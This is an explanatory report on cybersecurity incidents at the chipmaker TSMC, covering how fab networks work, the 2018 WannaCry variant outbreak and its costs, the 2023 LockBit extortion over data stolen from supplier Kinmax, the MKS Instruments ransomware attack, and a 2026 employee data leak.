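# TSMC security incidents: the 2018 WannaCry outbreak and the 2023 Kinmax supplier breach

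## The computers inside a chip factory

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987 and based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, is the world's largest contract manufacturer of computer chips. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry, malicious software that had spread around the world the year before, stopped production at several of its Taiwanese factories. The infection came in on a newly installed production machine. In June 2023 a criminal group called LockBit demanded $70 million from TSMC for data stolen from the systems of Kinmax, a Taiwanese company that supplied TSMC with IT services. Both incidents came through products or services TSMC had bought from other companies, and a chip factory depends on a very large number of such purchases.

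### TSMC's share of advanced chipmaking

TSMC manufactures chips for other companies and sells none under its own name. A customer such as Nvidia designs a chip and sends TSMC the finished layout, and TSMC makes many copies of the chip on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A chip factory is called a fab, and a company that makes chips for others is called a foundry. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC counted 534 customers and 12,682 products. Customers headquartered in North America brought in 75 percent of its revenue. TSMC makes the advanced chips in Nvidia's AI accelerators and AMD's server processors, along with the iPhone processors that Apple designs, according to 권 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*, on the Korean news site iNews24.

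TrendForce estimates in *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) that TSMC took 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly $40.2 billion. Samsung came second with 5.9 percent. TSMC's annual report gives a lower share, 40 percent for 2025, because it uses a wider market that includes packaging, testing and firms that make their own chip designs.

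Neither figure covers advanced chips alone, which TSMC defines as those of the 7-nanometer generation or newer. The nanometer number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means denser circuits. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 77 percent of its wafer revenue from these advanced generations (TSMC 2026), or somewhat under $31 billion. Of the other foundries in TrendForce's top ten, only Samsung and China's SMIC make such chips in any quantity, and together they took in about $6.3 billion from chips of every kind. TSMC's share of advanced contract manufacturing is therefore probably above 80 percent. This rough estimate leaves out Intel, which makes advanced processors mainly for itself.

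TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But the same report describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity. A customer also cannot simply move a finished design to another foundry, because engineers lay out each chip for one foundry's process. TrendForce found TSMC's 3-nanometer and 5/4-nanometer lines fully booked with orders for AI chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026).

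The options are narrower still because, for now, TSMC makes its newest generations of chips in Taiwan, where both incidents took place. It has a fab in Arizona that makes 4-nanometer chips, but it does not expect its second Arizona fab, the first there equipped for 3-nanometer chips, to start volume production until the second half of 2027.

### A wafer's path through a fab

A wafer enters the fab blank and leaves two or three months later covered in finished circuits. It goes through hundreds of steps, or more than a thousand for the most advanced chips. One machine lays down a thin film. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive layer, a third projects a pattern onto it, and others etch the pattern into the film, clean the surface, polish it flat and measure the result. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. These machines are called fab tools. Each has one or more computers built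 in, and some cost more than an airliner.

Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry most wafers between fab tools, in sealed pods that hold up to 25. When a pod arrives, the tool reads its identity tag and reports the arrival to a host computer. A central program, which stores the route for every batch, looks up the next step. The host then sends the tool a recipe, which lists the temperatures, gas flows, exposure times and other settings for that product at that step. When the tool finishes, it returns its sensor readings, and the central program assigns the pod to its next tool and calls a vehicle. Measurements on one batch also change the settings for later batches, so a measuring tool can affect an etching tool at the other end of the building.

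A fab that makes many products at once, on overlapping routes, cannot run from paper instructions, so everything in it has to share a network. TSMC used 305 distinct process technologies in 2025, and an operator who loaded the wrong recipe by hand could ruin a whole pod of wafers. *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (LaPedus, 2020) summarizes an outline of the arrangement that TSMC gave the industry in 2018. In that outline, each fab consists of a data center, host systems and equipment, all connected by one private network. This network, called the fab network, also carries the traffic for wafer transport.

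The traffic has grown since toolmakers began using sensor readings to predict a wafer's properties without measuring them. An executive at the Japanese toolmaker TEL, quoted by LaPedus, called the amount of data from tools and production lines "staggering." Disconnecting a tool from the network would make it safer but almost useless.

A fab runs day and night, so it has no idle shift in which to make up an hour lost to a stoppage. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* that TSMC took in $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 79 percent of its wafer revenue coming from advanced chips. Over the quarter's 92 days, that is about $508 million a day, or $21 million an hour. An hour's stoppage at one fab costs far less, because the figure covers all of TSMC's sites and the company is still paid for late wafers when they ship.

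A fab with more spare capacity can make up more of the production it loses in a stoppage. In 2025, TSMC shipped 15.0 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers across all its fabs and had capacity for more than 17 million, which suggests that the older lines could catch up after a short stop. A fully booked 3-nanometer line has no spare capacity for catching up. A stopped fab also saves little money, because most of its cost is in tools that TSMC has already paid for.

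The disruption also lasts longer than the stop. Some steps have to follow one another within hours, before moisture and air spoil the exposed surface, and a wafer that waits too long may need rework or be scrapped. Engineers have to bring each tool back to its working condition and run test wafers through it before using it for a customer's product. Meanwhile, the pods that piled up during the stop are waiting for the same tools.

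### Old operating systems and missing patches

According to TSMC's 2018 presentation, a large chipmaker might have 1,500 fab tools from 75 vendors, running some 30 types of operating system. Some tools contain eight computers. One might run the operator's screen while others control the robot arm, the process chambers and the cameras. Only complex tools have that many, so such a chipmaker would have between 1,500 and 12,000 computers in its tools. Its IT department chose very few of them, because they came inside the equipment with whatever software the vendor had built its product on.

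These computers go out of date long before the machines around them wear out. LaPedus puts the average life of an operating system in a fab tool at four to six years. Mark Kahwati of Teradyne, which makes chip-testing equipment, told him that capital equipment typically lasts three to four times as long as its operating system. Together, these figures imply that a tool lasts 12 to 24 years. Industrial controllers commonly stay in service for a similar period, 15 to 25 years, according to *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a survey of industrial security that covers power, water, manufacturing and hospitals.

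If nobody replaces the operating system, then, a tool spends between two-thirds and three-quarters of its life on software that its maker no longer fixes. The four-to-six-year figure may be too low. Microsoft issued security fixes for Windows 7 for just over ten years, from 2009 to 2020. But a toolmaker needs several years to develop a new model, so part of an operating system's supported life has usually passed by the time the tool reaches a fab. Even with a full ten years of fixes, a tool that runs for twenty years would go without them for half its life.

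Fabs also face newly obsolete systems each year, so replacing all the current ones would not solve the problem permanently. SEMI, the trade association for the chip-equipment industry, counted more than 20 operating system versions that went out of date or out of support between 1995 and 2018, and it expected one or two more types to follow each year.

Even while Microsoft still supports a version of Windows, its security patches can be slow to reach fab tools. An office computer installs a patch automatically overnight. On a fab tool, the operating system is one part of a product that may contain more than 50,000 parts from dozens of suppliers, and the vendor guarantees the performance of the whole. A patch that changes a driver or delays a signal by a few milliseconds could upset the control of a robot arm or a gas valve. The vendor therefore has to test the patch against its own control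 software, for each model and often for each version of a model, before it agrees to the change. A chipmaker that installs the patch without that agreement risks damaging wafers and losing its support contract.

Once the vendor agrees, the fab has to empty the tool, stop it, install the patch, restart it and run test wafers. It must repeat this on every tool of that type, losing output each time, to prevent an attack that might never come. Vardhan and colleagues list the same obstacles across industry: continuous operation, vendors' revalidation cycles and a lack of patching software suited to industrial machines. They add that availability matters more than confidentiality in such plants, because a control process that pauses for an update can make defective products or become unsafe.

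For production staff, leaving a working tool alone is reasonable on almost any given day, but the risk builds up unnoticed. Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, so a tool that misses the patch is in more danger after publication than before. With 75 vendors, the chipmaker also has to wait for 75 sets of test schedules. Large toolmakers have the resources for this work, but LaPedus notes that smaller ones may not.

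### What separation from the internet leaves open

Chipmakers have long relied on isolation to make up for all this. Aki Fujimura of the chip-software company D2S told LaPedus that in many fabs the equipment network has no physical connection to the office network or to any machine with outside access. Many fabs also ban USB sticks and mobile phones. An attacker who sends an infected email to an office worker therefore has no direct path from that worker's computer to a fab tool, and old software is much less dangerous when nobody outside can reach it than when it is on the open internet.

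The isolation is rarely complete, though. Vendors connect remotely to diagnose faults in their machines, and SEMI reported that chipmakers' use of remote diagnostic software more than doubled between February and April 2020, when the pandemic kept engineers at home.

A fab also has to let in new tools, whose computers arrive with software installed at the vendor's plant, and service engineers, who bring laptops, replacement parts and software updates. Vardhan and colleagues say malware usually enters networks with no outside connection through USB drives and engineers' laptops. Their example is Stuxnet, a program that entered the isolated network at Iran's Natanz nuclear site on USB drives and damaged centrifuges there. A firewall at the edge of a fab network inspects only the traffic that crosses the edge, so if technicians plug in an infected tool, the malicious traffic starts inside the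 network and never reaches the firewall.

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. It needs a flaw that many machines share and a connection between them, and a fab network full of unpatched tools has both. Windows computers exchange files through network port 445, which an early draft of the industry's security standard for fab tools singled out as one to avoid. TSMC helped lead the development of that standard. Chipmakers can slow a worm by dividing the network into sections and blocking any traffic that production does not require, but they cannot block all traffic because the hosts and the transport system have to reach every tool.

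Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals data so that its operators can demand payment. The German foundry X-Fab halted its IT systems and manufacturing sites after a ransomware attack in July 2020 and resumed work days later. WannaCry spread as a worm and encrypted files as ransomware. In a fab, the spreading can cause most of the damage, because a tool that crashes or has to be disconnected stops production whether or not anyone pays the ransom.

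Data extortion means demanding money in return for keeping stolen data private, whether or not the thieves have encrypted anything. It does not require access to the fab network. Foundries hold their customers' chip layouts and the details of their own manufacturing processes, both of which are worth a great deal to a competitor. Suppliers also hold information, such as the settings of the servers they install, on their own office networks, which the foundry does not run or monitor.

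## August 2018: a WannaCry variant stops production

### From Friday evening to Monday

On the evening of August 3, 2018, TSMC was installing a new fab tool in Taiwan. Staff were supposed to check new tools for viruses before connecting them to the network, but they connected this one unchecked, as TSMC (2018) explained three days later in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The tool carried a variant of WannaCry, which spread over the network to other computers running Windows 7 without a particular security patch.

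Infected tools crashed or restarted repeatedly. The worm also disabled some of the automated systems that carry wafers around a fab, and without those, even uninfected tools soon run out of wafers to process. It did not affect TSMC's primary computer systems, which hold production information and customer data.

TSMC's private network also linked its fabs to one another, so the worm could travel between sites. The trade site SemiMedia reported in *Infected by computer virus, TSMC production lines were shut down* (2018) that the worm spread from Fab 12 at the Hsinchu headquarters to Fab 15, which made 28-nanometer and 7-nanometer chips, and to Fab 14. TSMC never confirmed where the outbreak began or what route it took. In its August 5 press release, TSMC (2018) said only that the degree of infection varied by fab.

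The public first heard of the outbreak on Saturday, when local media reported that hackers had stopped some of TSMC's production lines. TSMC then posted a statement on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, according to *TSMC suffers computer virus attack; damage under control* (Tien and Huang, 2018). The company expected the lines to be back to normal in a day. Fortune's *iPhone Chipmaker Works to Recover After Getting Hit by Computer Virus* (2018) reported that Lora Ho, the chief financial officer, told Bloomberg that viruses had attacked TSMC before but had never affected its production lines.

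Recovery took longer than the one day forecast. TSMC had restored about 80 percent of the affected tools by 14:00 on Sunday, August 5, and restored the rest on Monday, August 6. The 7-nanometer fabs took the longest, according to Chen, who covered Monday's news conference for the *Taipei Times*. TSMC did not say why. Its newest process had the tightest tolerances, so engineers may have needed to run more test wafers there before trusting the tools again.

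### How the original WannaCry worked

WannaCry first appeared on May 12, 2017, and spread to more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's 2019 study for the security company Sophos, divides the program into a worm, a kill switch and a ransomware component.

The worm contacts the file-sharing service on other Windows computers, on the local network and at random internet addresses. A flaw in that service lets a stranger run code on the computer by sending it a message. WannaCry exploits the flaw with EternalBlue, a tool that allegedly came from the US National Security Agency and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen and leaked. The worm then copies itself to the new computer and starts the copy, which looks for more computers to infect.

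Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017, two months before WannaCry appeared and nearly 17 months before the outbreak at TSMC. Windows 7 was still receiving security fixes in 2018, so obsolete software did not cause the delay in patching. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, attributed the delay to the need for suppliers' cooperation and downtime, both common obstacles.

The patch closes the flaw on the computer that receives it, but Mackenzie notes that if the worm is already running there, that computer keeps attacking others. Patching infected tools without shutting them down would therefore have left the worm on a fab's network. TSMC shut the affected tools down and then patched them.

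Before doing anything else, a new copy of the original WannaCry tried to reach a web address made of a long string of random-looking letters. If it got a reply, it stopped. Nobody knows for certain why its creators included this kill switch. Mackenzie thinks they probably wanted to hide from security researchers, who run suspicious programs in sealed test environments. Some of these environments fake a reply from any web address, so a reply from an address that nobody owned was a sign that the program was being tested. On the first day of the attack, two British researchers, Marcus Hutchins and Jamie Hankins, registered the address. From then on, any new copy that could reach the internet got a reply and shut itself off.

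If the program received no answer, it kept spreading. It also unpacked a password-protected archive containing the ransomware, which encrypted the computer's files and displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin.

### Why the TSMC variant could spread without encrypting

The kill switch that was holding the original WannaCry in check elsewhere could not have protected an isolated network. It worked only if the worm got an answer from a particular web address, and a fab tool with no route to the internet gets none. Chipmakers relied on this isolation for protection, but it would have let even the original worm carry on.

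The original WannaCry could therefore explain the spread at TSMC, but explaining the lack of encryption requires a variant. Wei told the news conference that the virus had encrypted none of TSMC's data and that the company had received no ransom demand, Chen reported. The original program, left to run, would have encrypted data and displayed a ransom demand on the screen.

Sophos found a likely explanation when it studied the copies of WannaCry still in circulation. Between October and December 2018, its software blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect customers' computers. The attempts used 12,481 different files, and the original WannaCry file appeared only 40 times. Mackenzie's team obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8 percent of the attempts, and all of them could bypass the kill switch. About half had a changed or missing web address. In others, somebody had altered a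 few instructions so that the program would attack regardless of the response it received from the address. The changes looked like direct edits to the finished program, which suggests that WannaCry's creators did not make them.

The archive was corrupt in all 2,725 files. When the researchers ran a selection of them, including the ten most common, they encrypted nothing and left no ransom note. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover*, a summary of the study, describes virtually all the variants the company had found as unable to encrypt files. The worm does not need the archive to spread, so a corrupt archive disables the ransomware but not the worm. The corruption may even help the worm survive, because people who notice encrypted files clean up the computer, while an infection they don't notice can last for years.

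TSMC called its virus a variant of WannaCry, and what Wei described matches these broken copies. The dates also fit, because the file behind 29 percent of Sophos' detections had appeared on a public malware-scanning site on May 14, 2017, almost 15 months before TSMC's outbreak. But TSMC never published its sample, so the match is an inference. Sophos also collected its data a few months after the outbreak, from ordinary computers with internet access, and fab tools might have picked up a rarer variant.

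A variant that displayed no ransom note would help explain how an infected tool could leave a supplier's plant, since the supplier's engineers would have had little reason to suspect an infection.

TSMC did not explain why its tools crashed. EternalBlue corrupts memory in the core of Windows, and a failed attempt can crash the computer. The computer then restarts, still unpatched, and another infected machine can attack it again. This cycle would produce the continual rebooting TSMC described, which harms production on a fab tool as much as encryption does.

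### Changing accounts of the cause

In its August 5 press release, TSMC blamed the outbreak on "misoperation" during the installation of software for a new tool. In a filing the next day, the company explained that nobody had isolated the tool and confirmed that it was free of viruses before connecting it. Wei told reporters that the outbreak was "purely our negligence," according to SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt*.

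By October he had added a second cause, telling analysts that "the infection was due to misoperation and insufficient firewall controls," according to TSMC's *Q3 FY2018 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2018). TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2018 that the new equipment had contained malicious software unknown to the company, that its own staff had made the mistake during installation, and that its firewalls had failed to stop the software from spreading.

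Some press accounts blamed the supplier instead. The Hacker News (2018) attributed to TSMC a statement that a supplier had installed tainted software without a virus scan. Both versions may describe the same installation, since a vendor's engineers commonly work alongside the fab's staff when a tool goes in. The annual report deserves more weight on who was responsible for the virus scan. TSMC had months to investigate before publishing it, and a company has little reason to blame its own employees in a document for shareholders if it can fairly blame a supplier.

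The later accounts are also more useful than Wei's first one. A skipped scan explains how the worm got in, but not how one tool could disrupt several fabs. For the worm to spread that far, the network had to let file-sharing traffic pass between sites, and many computers had to lack a patch that was well over a year old. TSMC had installed tens of thousands of tools by Wei's count, so somebody was bound to skip a check eventually.

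Wei denied rumors of a targeted cyberattack, an insider and sabotage with a USB drive. The evidence supports him, since WannaCry picks its victims automatically and an extortionist would have asked for money. However, the denials rest on TSMC's own investigation, because no outside investigator has published findings. Wei declined to identify the tool or its supplier, or to say whether TSMC planned legal action, but he said that new tools do not normally carry viruses.

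### Delayed revenue and the booked loss

Before the outbreak, TSMC had forecast revenue of $8.45 billion to $8.55 billion for the third quarter of 2018. On August 5 it estimated that the outbreak would reduce this by about 3 percent, or $255 million at the middle of the range. The next day it lowered the estimate to no more than 2 percent, or $170 million, and confirmed that the virus was WannaCry. An article in The Hacker News that also identified the virus as WannaCry still gave a possible impact of $256 million.

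Two percent of a 92-day quarter is about 44 hours of company-wide revenue. That is roughly the time between Friday evening and Sunday afternoon, when TSMC had most of the affected tools running again. The estimate therefore suggests that the outbreak either hit a large part of TSMC's output or hit the most valuable lines hardest. It is not enough to determine which, because production also runs slowly for a while after a restart.

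Both percentages referred to wafers that TSMC expected to ship late, and customers would still pay for them. TSMC (2018) reported in its third-quarter results that it had made up about 75 percent of the affected shipments before the end of September. If the 2 percent estimate was right, only about $43 million of revenue moved into the fourth quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $8.49 billion, within the range TSMC had forecast before the outbreak.

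TSMC recorded a loss of NT$2,596 million, or $85 million, under cost of revenue for the quarter, but did not itemize it. Stoppages of this kind typically lead to scrapped wafers, rework and extra labor, and shipping the delayed wafers later does not recover those costs. The $85 million should not be added to the $170 million, because the first is a lasting cost and the second is mostly delayed revenue.

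The loss equaled 1.0 percent of the quarter's revenue. This matches TSMC's early estimate that the outbreak would lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by about one percentage point. The quarter's margin was 47.4 percent and would have been about 48.4 percent without the loss. Ho told analysts in October that the margin fell only 0.4 points from the second quarter because a favorable exchange rate offset the effect of the virus.

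TSMC had to bear the loss itself. Ho said at the August news conference that insurers covered only losses from the theft of customers' personal data, and that TSMC would owe customers no penalties for late deliveries. TSMC was increasing production for Apple's next iPhones at the time, and the brokerage KGI Securities expected delays to those chips, according to ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry* (2018). KGI did not expect the phones to be late, because manufacturers normally build up a surplus before a launch. TSMC's shares fell only 0.61 percent on the day of the news conference.

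This was a small loss for a company with quarterly net income of NT$89 billion. Five months later, a batch of bad photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in chipmaking, cost TSMC more, at NT$3.4 billion. The worm did limited financial damage partly because TSMC had enough room in its schedule to catch up. Its 3-nanometer lines, fully booked in 2026, would not have that room.

### The figure of 10,000 machines

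Many accounts say the worm infected more than 10,000 machines. The Hacker News published this figure in August 2018 without a source, and no earlier appearance is known. Paganini's *TSMC Chip Maker confirms its facilities were infected with WannaCry ransomware* repeated it in nearly the same words, also without a source. That article is not independent support, because its author's note lists Paganini as a member of The Hacker News team.

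TSMC does not appear to have confirmed the number. Its press release, filing and annual report refer to "a number of" computer systems and fab tools. TSMC said it had restored 80 percent of the affected tools but did not give a total.

The figure of 10,000 machines is possible if "machines" means computers, including those that ran the wafer transport. A large chipmaker with 1,500 fab tools would have up to 12,000 computers in them, at eight per tool, and TSMC was larger than most. Even so, the worm would have had to reach a very large share of TSMC's computers. Ten thousand separate fab tools is harder to believe. Without a source, the number is best treated as a rumor.

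### TSMC's fixes

TSMC first installed the missing patch, and by August 6, less than three days after the outbreak started, it had patched all the affected tools and transport systems. At a news conference that day, Wei said it was difficult to keep Windows 7 machines up to date. The main difficulty was that patching interrupted production, but the worm had already stopped these tools. TSMC did not disclose whether the toolmakers had time to test the patch with their own software first.

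Wei also promised a system that would block any unverified machine from connecting to the private network, and he did not expect it to add much to operating expenses. In remarks published by ITPro, he said the system would work without human intervention because people will always make mistakes. On the October 18 earnings call, he listed it among the measures TSMC was putting in place, along with stronger firewalls to isolate the fabs from one another and network controls on each computer. Work to make the tools more resistant to infection was still going on.

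These measures address the failures that TSMC had admitted. If the automated check works, a technician can no longer connect an unscanned tool by mistake. If an infected tool still gets through, the firewalls should confine the worm to one fab, and the controls on each computer should slow its spread within that fab. The measures do not make patching easier, so a worm that exploits a newer flaw could still infect vulnerable tools in any part of the network it reaches. They also do not require toolmakers to deliver clean machines. Industry standards for that, SEMI E187 and E188, arrived only in 2022.

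Wei told reporters in August that there would be no more human errors, but TSMC's annual report warned shareholders that the company could not rule out further attacks by malicious software. The report also said that TSMC shared highly sensitive information with outside service providers. Some of them kept it on their own networks, where TSMC's new firewalls could not protect it, and TSMC had no assurance that each provider would follow the security rules in its contract.

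## June 2023 to November 2026: data stolen from TSMC's suppliers

### The Kinmax breach

Kinmax Technology is an IT company founded in 2001 with offices in Hsinchu, where TSMC also has offices. It installs servers, storage and networks for other businesses, and its engineers prepare systems in a test area before delivery. In June 2023 attackers broke into that area and took settings that Kinmax had prepared for customers, including TSMC. Unlike the 2018 outbreak, the attack did not stop any fab tools.

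The first public sign of the theft came on Wednesday, June 28, when a hacker known as Bassterlord began posting screenshots on Twitter of what looked like an attack on TSMC in progress. Bassterlord was an affiliate of LockBit, which supplies ransomware to other criminals. The screenshots showed email addresses, access to applications and login details for internal systems, according to Toulas in *TSMC denies LockBit hack as ransomware gang demands $70 million*. The thread later disappeared.

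Kinmax said it discovered the intrusion on the morning of June 29. Because Taiwan is hours ahead of Europe and America, the discovery may have come soon after the first screenshots appeared, and those posts may have alerted the company. Kinmax shut down the affected systems, notified its customer the same day and called in an outside security team. It reported stolen information but did not mention encrypted files, so the attackers appear to have relied only on the stolen data for extortion.

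Also on June 29, LockBit added TSMC to its leak site, where it lists victims and publishes data from those who refuse to pay. The group demanded $70 million to delete or return the data. If TSMC refused, the post said, LockBit would also publish "points of entry into the network and passwords and logins company." TSMC had seven days at first, but LockBit soon moved the deadline to August 6, according to SecurityWeek's *TSMC Says Supplier Hacked After Ransomware Group Claims Attack on Chip Giant*. The reason for the extension is unknown. It could be a sign of negotiations, or LockBit may have wanted to keep a famous name on its site for longer.

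### Why LockBit named the customer

LockBit's core members wrote the ransomware and ran the leak site. Affiliates chose the victims, broke into their networks and stole the data. When a victim paid, the affiliate usually kept 80 percent of the ransom and the core group took the rest. Researchers at vx-underground, a site that tracks cybercrime, attributed the attack to a group of affiliates called the National Hazard Agency, according to The Record's *Semiconductor giant says IT supplier was attacked; LockBit makes related claims*.

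Under this arrangement, whoever wrote the leak-site entry may have known only what the affiliate told them. Toulas suspected a mix-up over whose systems the attackers had entered, which is plausible because the stolen files carried TSMC's name. Kinmax gave a different explanation in a longer statement, which Neowin reproduced in *TSMC confirms partner affected by LockBit cyberattack but there is good news*. The company said a customer's name in the test area had attracted the attackers, who then tried to reach that customer's sensitive information through Kinmax.

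Whether or not there was a mix-up, LockBit had a financial reason to name TSMC. Kinmax was far too small to pay $70 million. TSMC had taken in about $57 billion in 2021, so the ransom was roughly 11 hours of its revenue. The demand was still enormous for a ransomware group. ITPro's *TSMC faces $70 million LockBit ransom demand following hardware supplier breach* ranked it level with one that another group, REvil, made after attacking the software company Kaseya. US agencies estimated that LockBit had collected at least $91 million from all its American victims since January 2020, and $70 million would have equaled about three-quarters of that.

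### Conflicting accounts of the theft

LockBit, Kinmax and TSMC described the same theft in very different terms.

| | Systems entered | Data taken | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | TSMC's own, by implication | Network entry points, passwords and logins | Publication unless TSMC paid $70 million |
| Kinmax | One internal test environment | Mostly default installation settings, with customers' names | No damage to the customer and no intrusion into its systems |
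| TSMC | A supplier's | Information about the initial setup of servers | No effect on operations or customer information |

LockBit's evidence was weak. Its entry included four documents, among them an email, a brochure and what looked like configuration settings. According to Creative Collaboration's *TSMC says some of its data was swept up in a hack* (2023), a repost of an Ars Technica article, the documents referred to TSMC only indirectly and contained nothing obviously sensitive. HotHardware's *LockBit Ransomware Gang Takes $70M Chip Shot At TSMC* reported that the attackers also circulated a screenshot that appeared to show them inside a TSMC storage server made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The screenshot fits Kinmax's account as well as LockBit's, because an integrator preparing such a server for TSMC could easily have the same screen, with TSMC's name on it, in its own test area.

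The companies' version is more likely because an extortionist with working TSMC passwords would have had good reason to show something more alarming. But both companies had an interest in playing down the theft, and neither published an outside investigator's findings.

TSMC also told reporters that the thieves had stolen none of its data, according to the Taipei Times. This is true only if "its data" means data taken from TSMC's own systems. The stolen settings came from Kinmax's systems, but Creative Collaboration described them as settings for servers in TSMC's corporate network.

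TSMC was probably not the only customer affected, since Kinmax apologized to "customers" whose names had leaked. SecurityWeek described Nvidia, Cisco and Microsoft as Kinmax's partners, while Neowin described them as customers. They were more likely partners, because an integrator normally installs the products of companies like these. Kinmax removed several partners' names from its website on June 30.

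### When server settings help an intruder

A server's setup files typically record its name, network address and software versions, and the accounts its administrators will use. They may also contain a starting password, which is useful to an intruder only if the customer never changed it and the intruder can reach the server.

The other details mainly help someone already inside the customer's network. They show which machines are worth attacking and which known flaws to try, so the intruder can do less of the scanning that might trigger an alarm. Engineers' names and email addresses also help an attacker outside the network, who can use them to write a convincing message about a real delivery.

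This information loses value once the customer changes the passwords, assigns new addresses and updates the software. TSMC said it put every hardware component through "extensive checks and adjustments," including security settings, before installation. If its staff did this for every server, the stolen defaults would have been close to useless. But in 2018 its staff had connected a new fab tool without the virus scan that TSMC required for every new tool.

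The attackers could have done more harm by changing the settings than by copying them. An attacker who controls the environment where an integrator prepares servers can plant malicious software in systems that customers then install, much as the infected tool brought WannaCry into TSMC's fabs. Nobody has reported such tampering at Kinmax, and the company said the outside team had found the rest of its network undamaged.

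TSMC immediately stopped exchanging data with Kinmax, which closed off one route for a further attack. TSMC also said it would keep raising security awareness among its suppliers and making sure they met its security standards. It did not explain in the statement how it trained suppliers or checked their compliance.

### After the August deadline

TSMC had no plans to pay, according to TechNode's *TSMC receives 70 million ransom demand from hacker for stolen data* (2023), which cited the Taiwanese site iThome. No public record shows that anyone paid, or that LockBit published the files after August 6.

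If LockBit did not publish the Kinmax files, that suggests a secret payment much less strongly than it would with most extortion groups. On August 15, nine days after the deadline, DiMaggio (2023) wrote in *The Ransomware Diaries* that LockBit often failed to publish stolen data because it lacked the storage and bandwidth, and that it used claims on its leak site to hide the problem. Sophos' *LockBit in action* likewise found that many of the group's claims of publication were false, with no files online after the deadline, and added that in some cases there may have been no data to publish. LockBit may also have released the Kinmax files without anyone finding them worth reporting.

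On February 20, 2024, British, American and other law enforcement agencies announced that they had taken over LockBit's leak site and seized servers. Britain's National Crime Agency found that the servers held data from victims who had paid a ransom, so a payment from TSMC would not have guaranteed that LockBit would delete the stolen data.

On the same day, the US Treasury sanctioned Ivan Kondratyev, a Russian whom it identified as Bassterlord. It called him the leader of the National Hazard Society, which is probably the group that vx-underground had named in the TSMC case. A US indictment accused him of attacking targets in several places, including Taiwan, but did not name the Taiwanese victims. In May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned another Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, whom they identified as LockBit's administrator.

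LockBit returned within days of the police action, but it could not always carry out its threats. It threatened to publish documents from Fulton County, Georgia, on February 29 unless it received a ransom. That morning it removed the county's entry and claimed that the county had paid, according to Krebs on Security's *Tag Archives*. The county denied paying.

LockBit's own records leaked in May 2025. Someone defaced one of its administration panels and added a link to files from the server, including private messages, according to *LockBit Ransomware Admin Panel Hacked, Leaks Reveal Inside Details*, from the Tainan Branch of the Administrative Enforcement Agency. The leaked negotiations ran from December 2024 to April 2025, too late to include any talks over the Kinmax data.

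### The attack on MKS Instruments

TSMC could keep its fabs running without Kinmax, but the chip industry would have had more trouble doing without MKS Instruments. MKS, an American company, makes vacuum gauges, gas controls, power supplies and other parts that toolmakers build into fab tools. On February 3, 2023, four months before the Kinmax breach, it found ransomware on its systems, including some it used for production, and suspended work at some of its sites. MKS later told investors to expect at least $200 million less revenue in the first quarter.

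On February 16, Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of fab tools, said that a cybersecurity incident at a supplier would reduce its revenue by about $250 million in the quarter ending in April. It did not name the supplier, but analysts identified it as MKS. Applied forecast revenue of about $6.4 billion after allowing for the incident, so it expected to lose nearly 4 percent of its sales. It reported $6.63 billion, so it may have made up much of the shortfall before the quarter ended, although stronger sales of other products could also explain the difference.

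The $250 million forecast is more than the $170 million of revenue that TSMC expected its own outbreak to delay in 2018. The missing parts cost far less than the machines that needed them, but a toolmaker cannot ship a fab tool without its gas controls. Such an attack affects chipmakers later and less directly, because their existing tools keep running while new tools and spare parts arrive late. The delays matter most when a company is trying to expand production lines that are already full.

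### The employee data of November 2026

On November 8, 2026, a seller on a criminal forum offered 6.9 gigabytes of data about TSMC employees for 3 bitcoin, or about $200,000 (Greig, 2026, *TSMC confirms employee data breach tied to cloud service provider*). The seller claimed to have 46,000 records and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought them within a week (張, 2026, *驚傳4.6萬筆員工個資外洩！台積電今證實*). Anyone could buy the data, and LockBit had demanded 350 times as much.

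TSMC confirmed part of this on November 12, in a statement in Taiwan and a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It said that information about some current and former employees had appeared on an outside website without authorization. The information matched data held by a cloud service provider, which TSMC did not name. The company said it had found no evidence of an intrusion into its own systems and that the information was unrelated to production or customers. It was notifying the people affected and working with the provider, the authorities and an outside security firm.

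TSMC did not confirm the number of records or the kinds of information in them, so the seller is the only source for those details. *台積電驚爆員工個資外流！公司稱「系統未見入侵證據」，問題出在雲端廠商？* (林, 2026) describes a sample file of 499 records, each with 19 fields, including names, birth dates, job titles, national identity numbers, home addresses, bank details, and the phone numbers and addresses of emergency contacts. Even if the sample is genuine, it covers only about 1 percent of the records the seller claimed to have.

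The claimed size works out to about 150 kilobytes per record, far more than 19 short text fields would take up. If the seller's figures are right, most of the collection must be something else, such as photographs or scanned documents.

It is also unclear how the thieves got the data. Greig's article says criminals breached the cloud provider, but TSMC said only that the data matched. A match shows where one copy was stored. The thieves could have broken into the provider or logged in with a password stolen from someone at TSMC or another contractor. 林 also cautions against treating the provider as the confirmed source of the leak.

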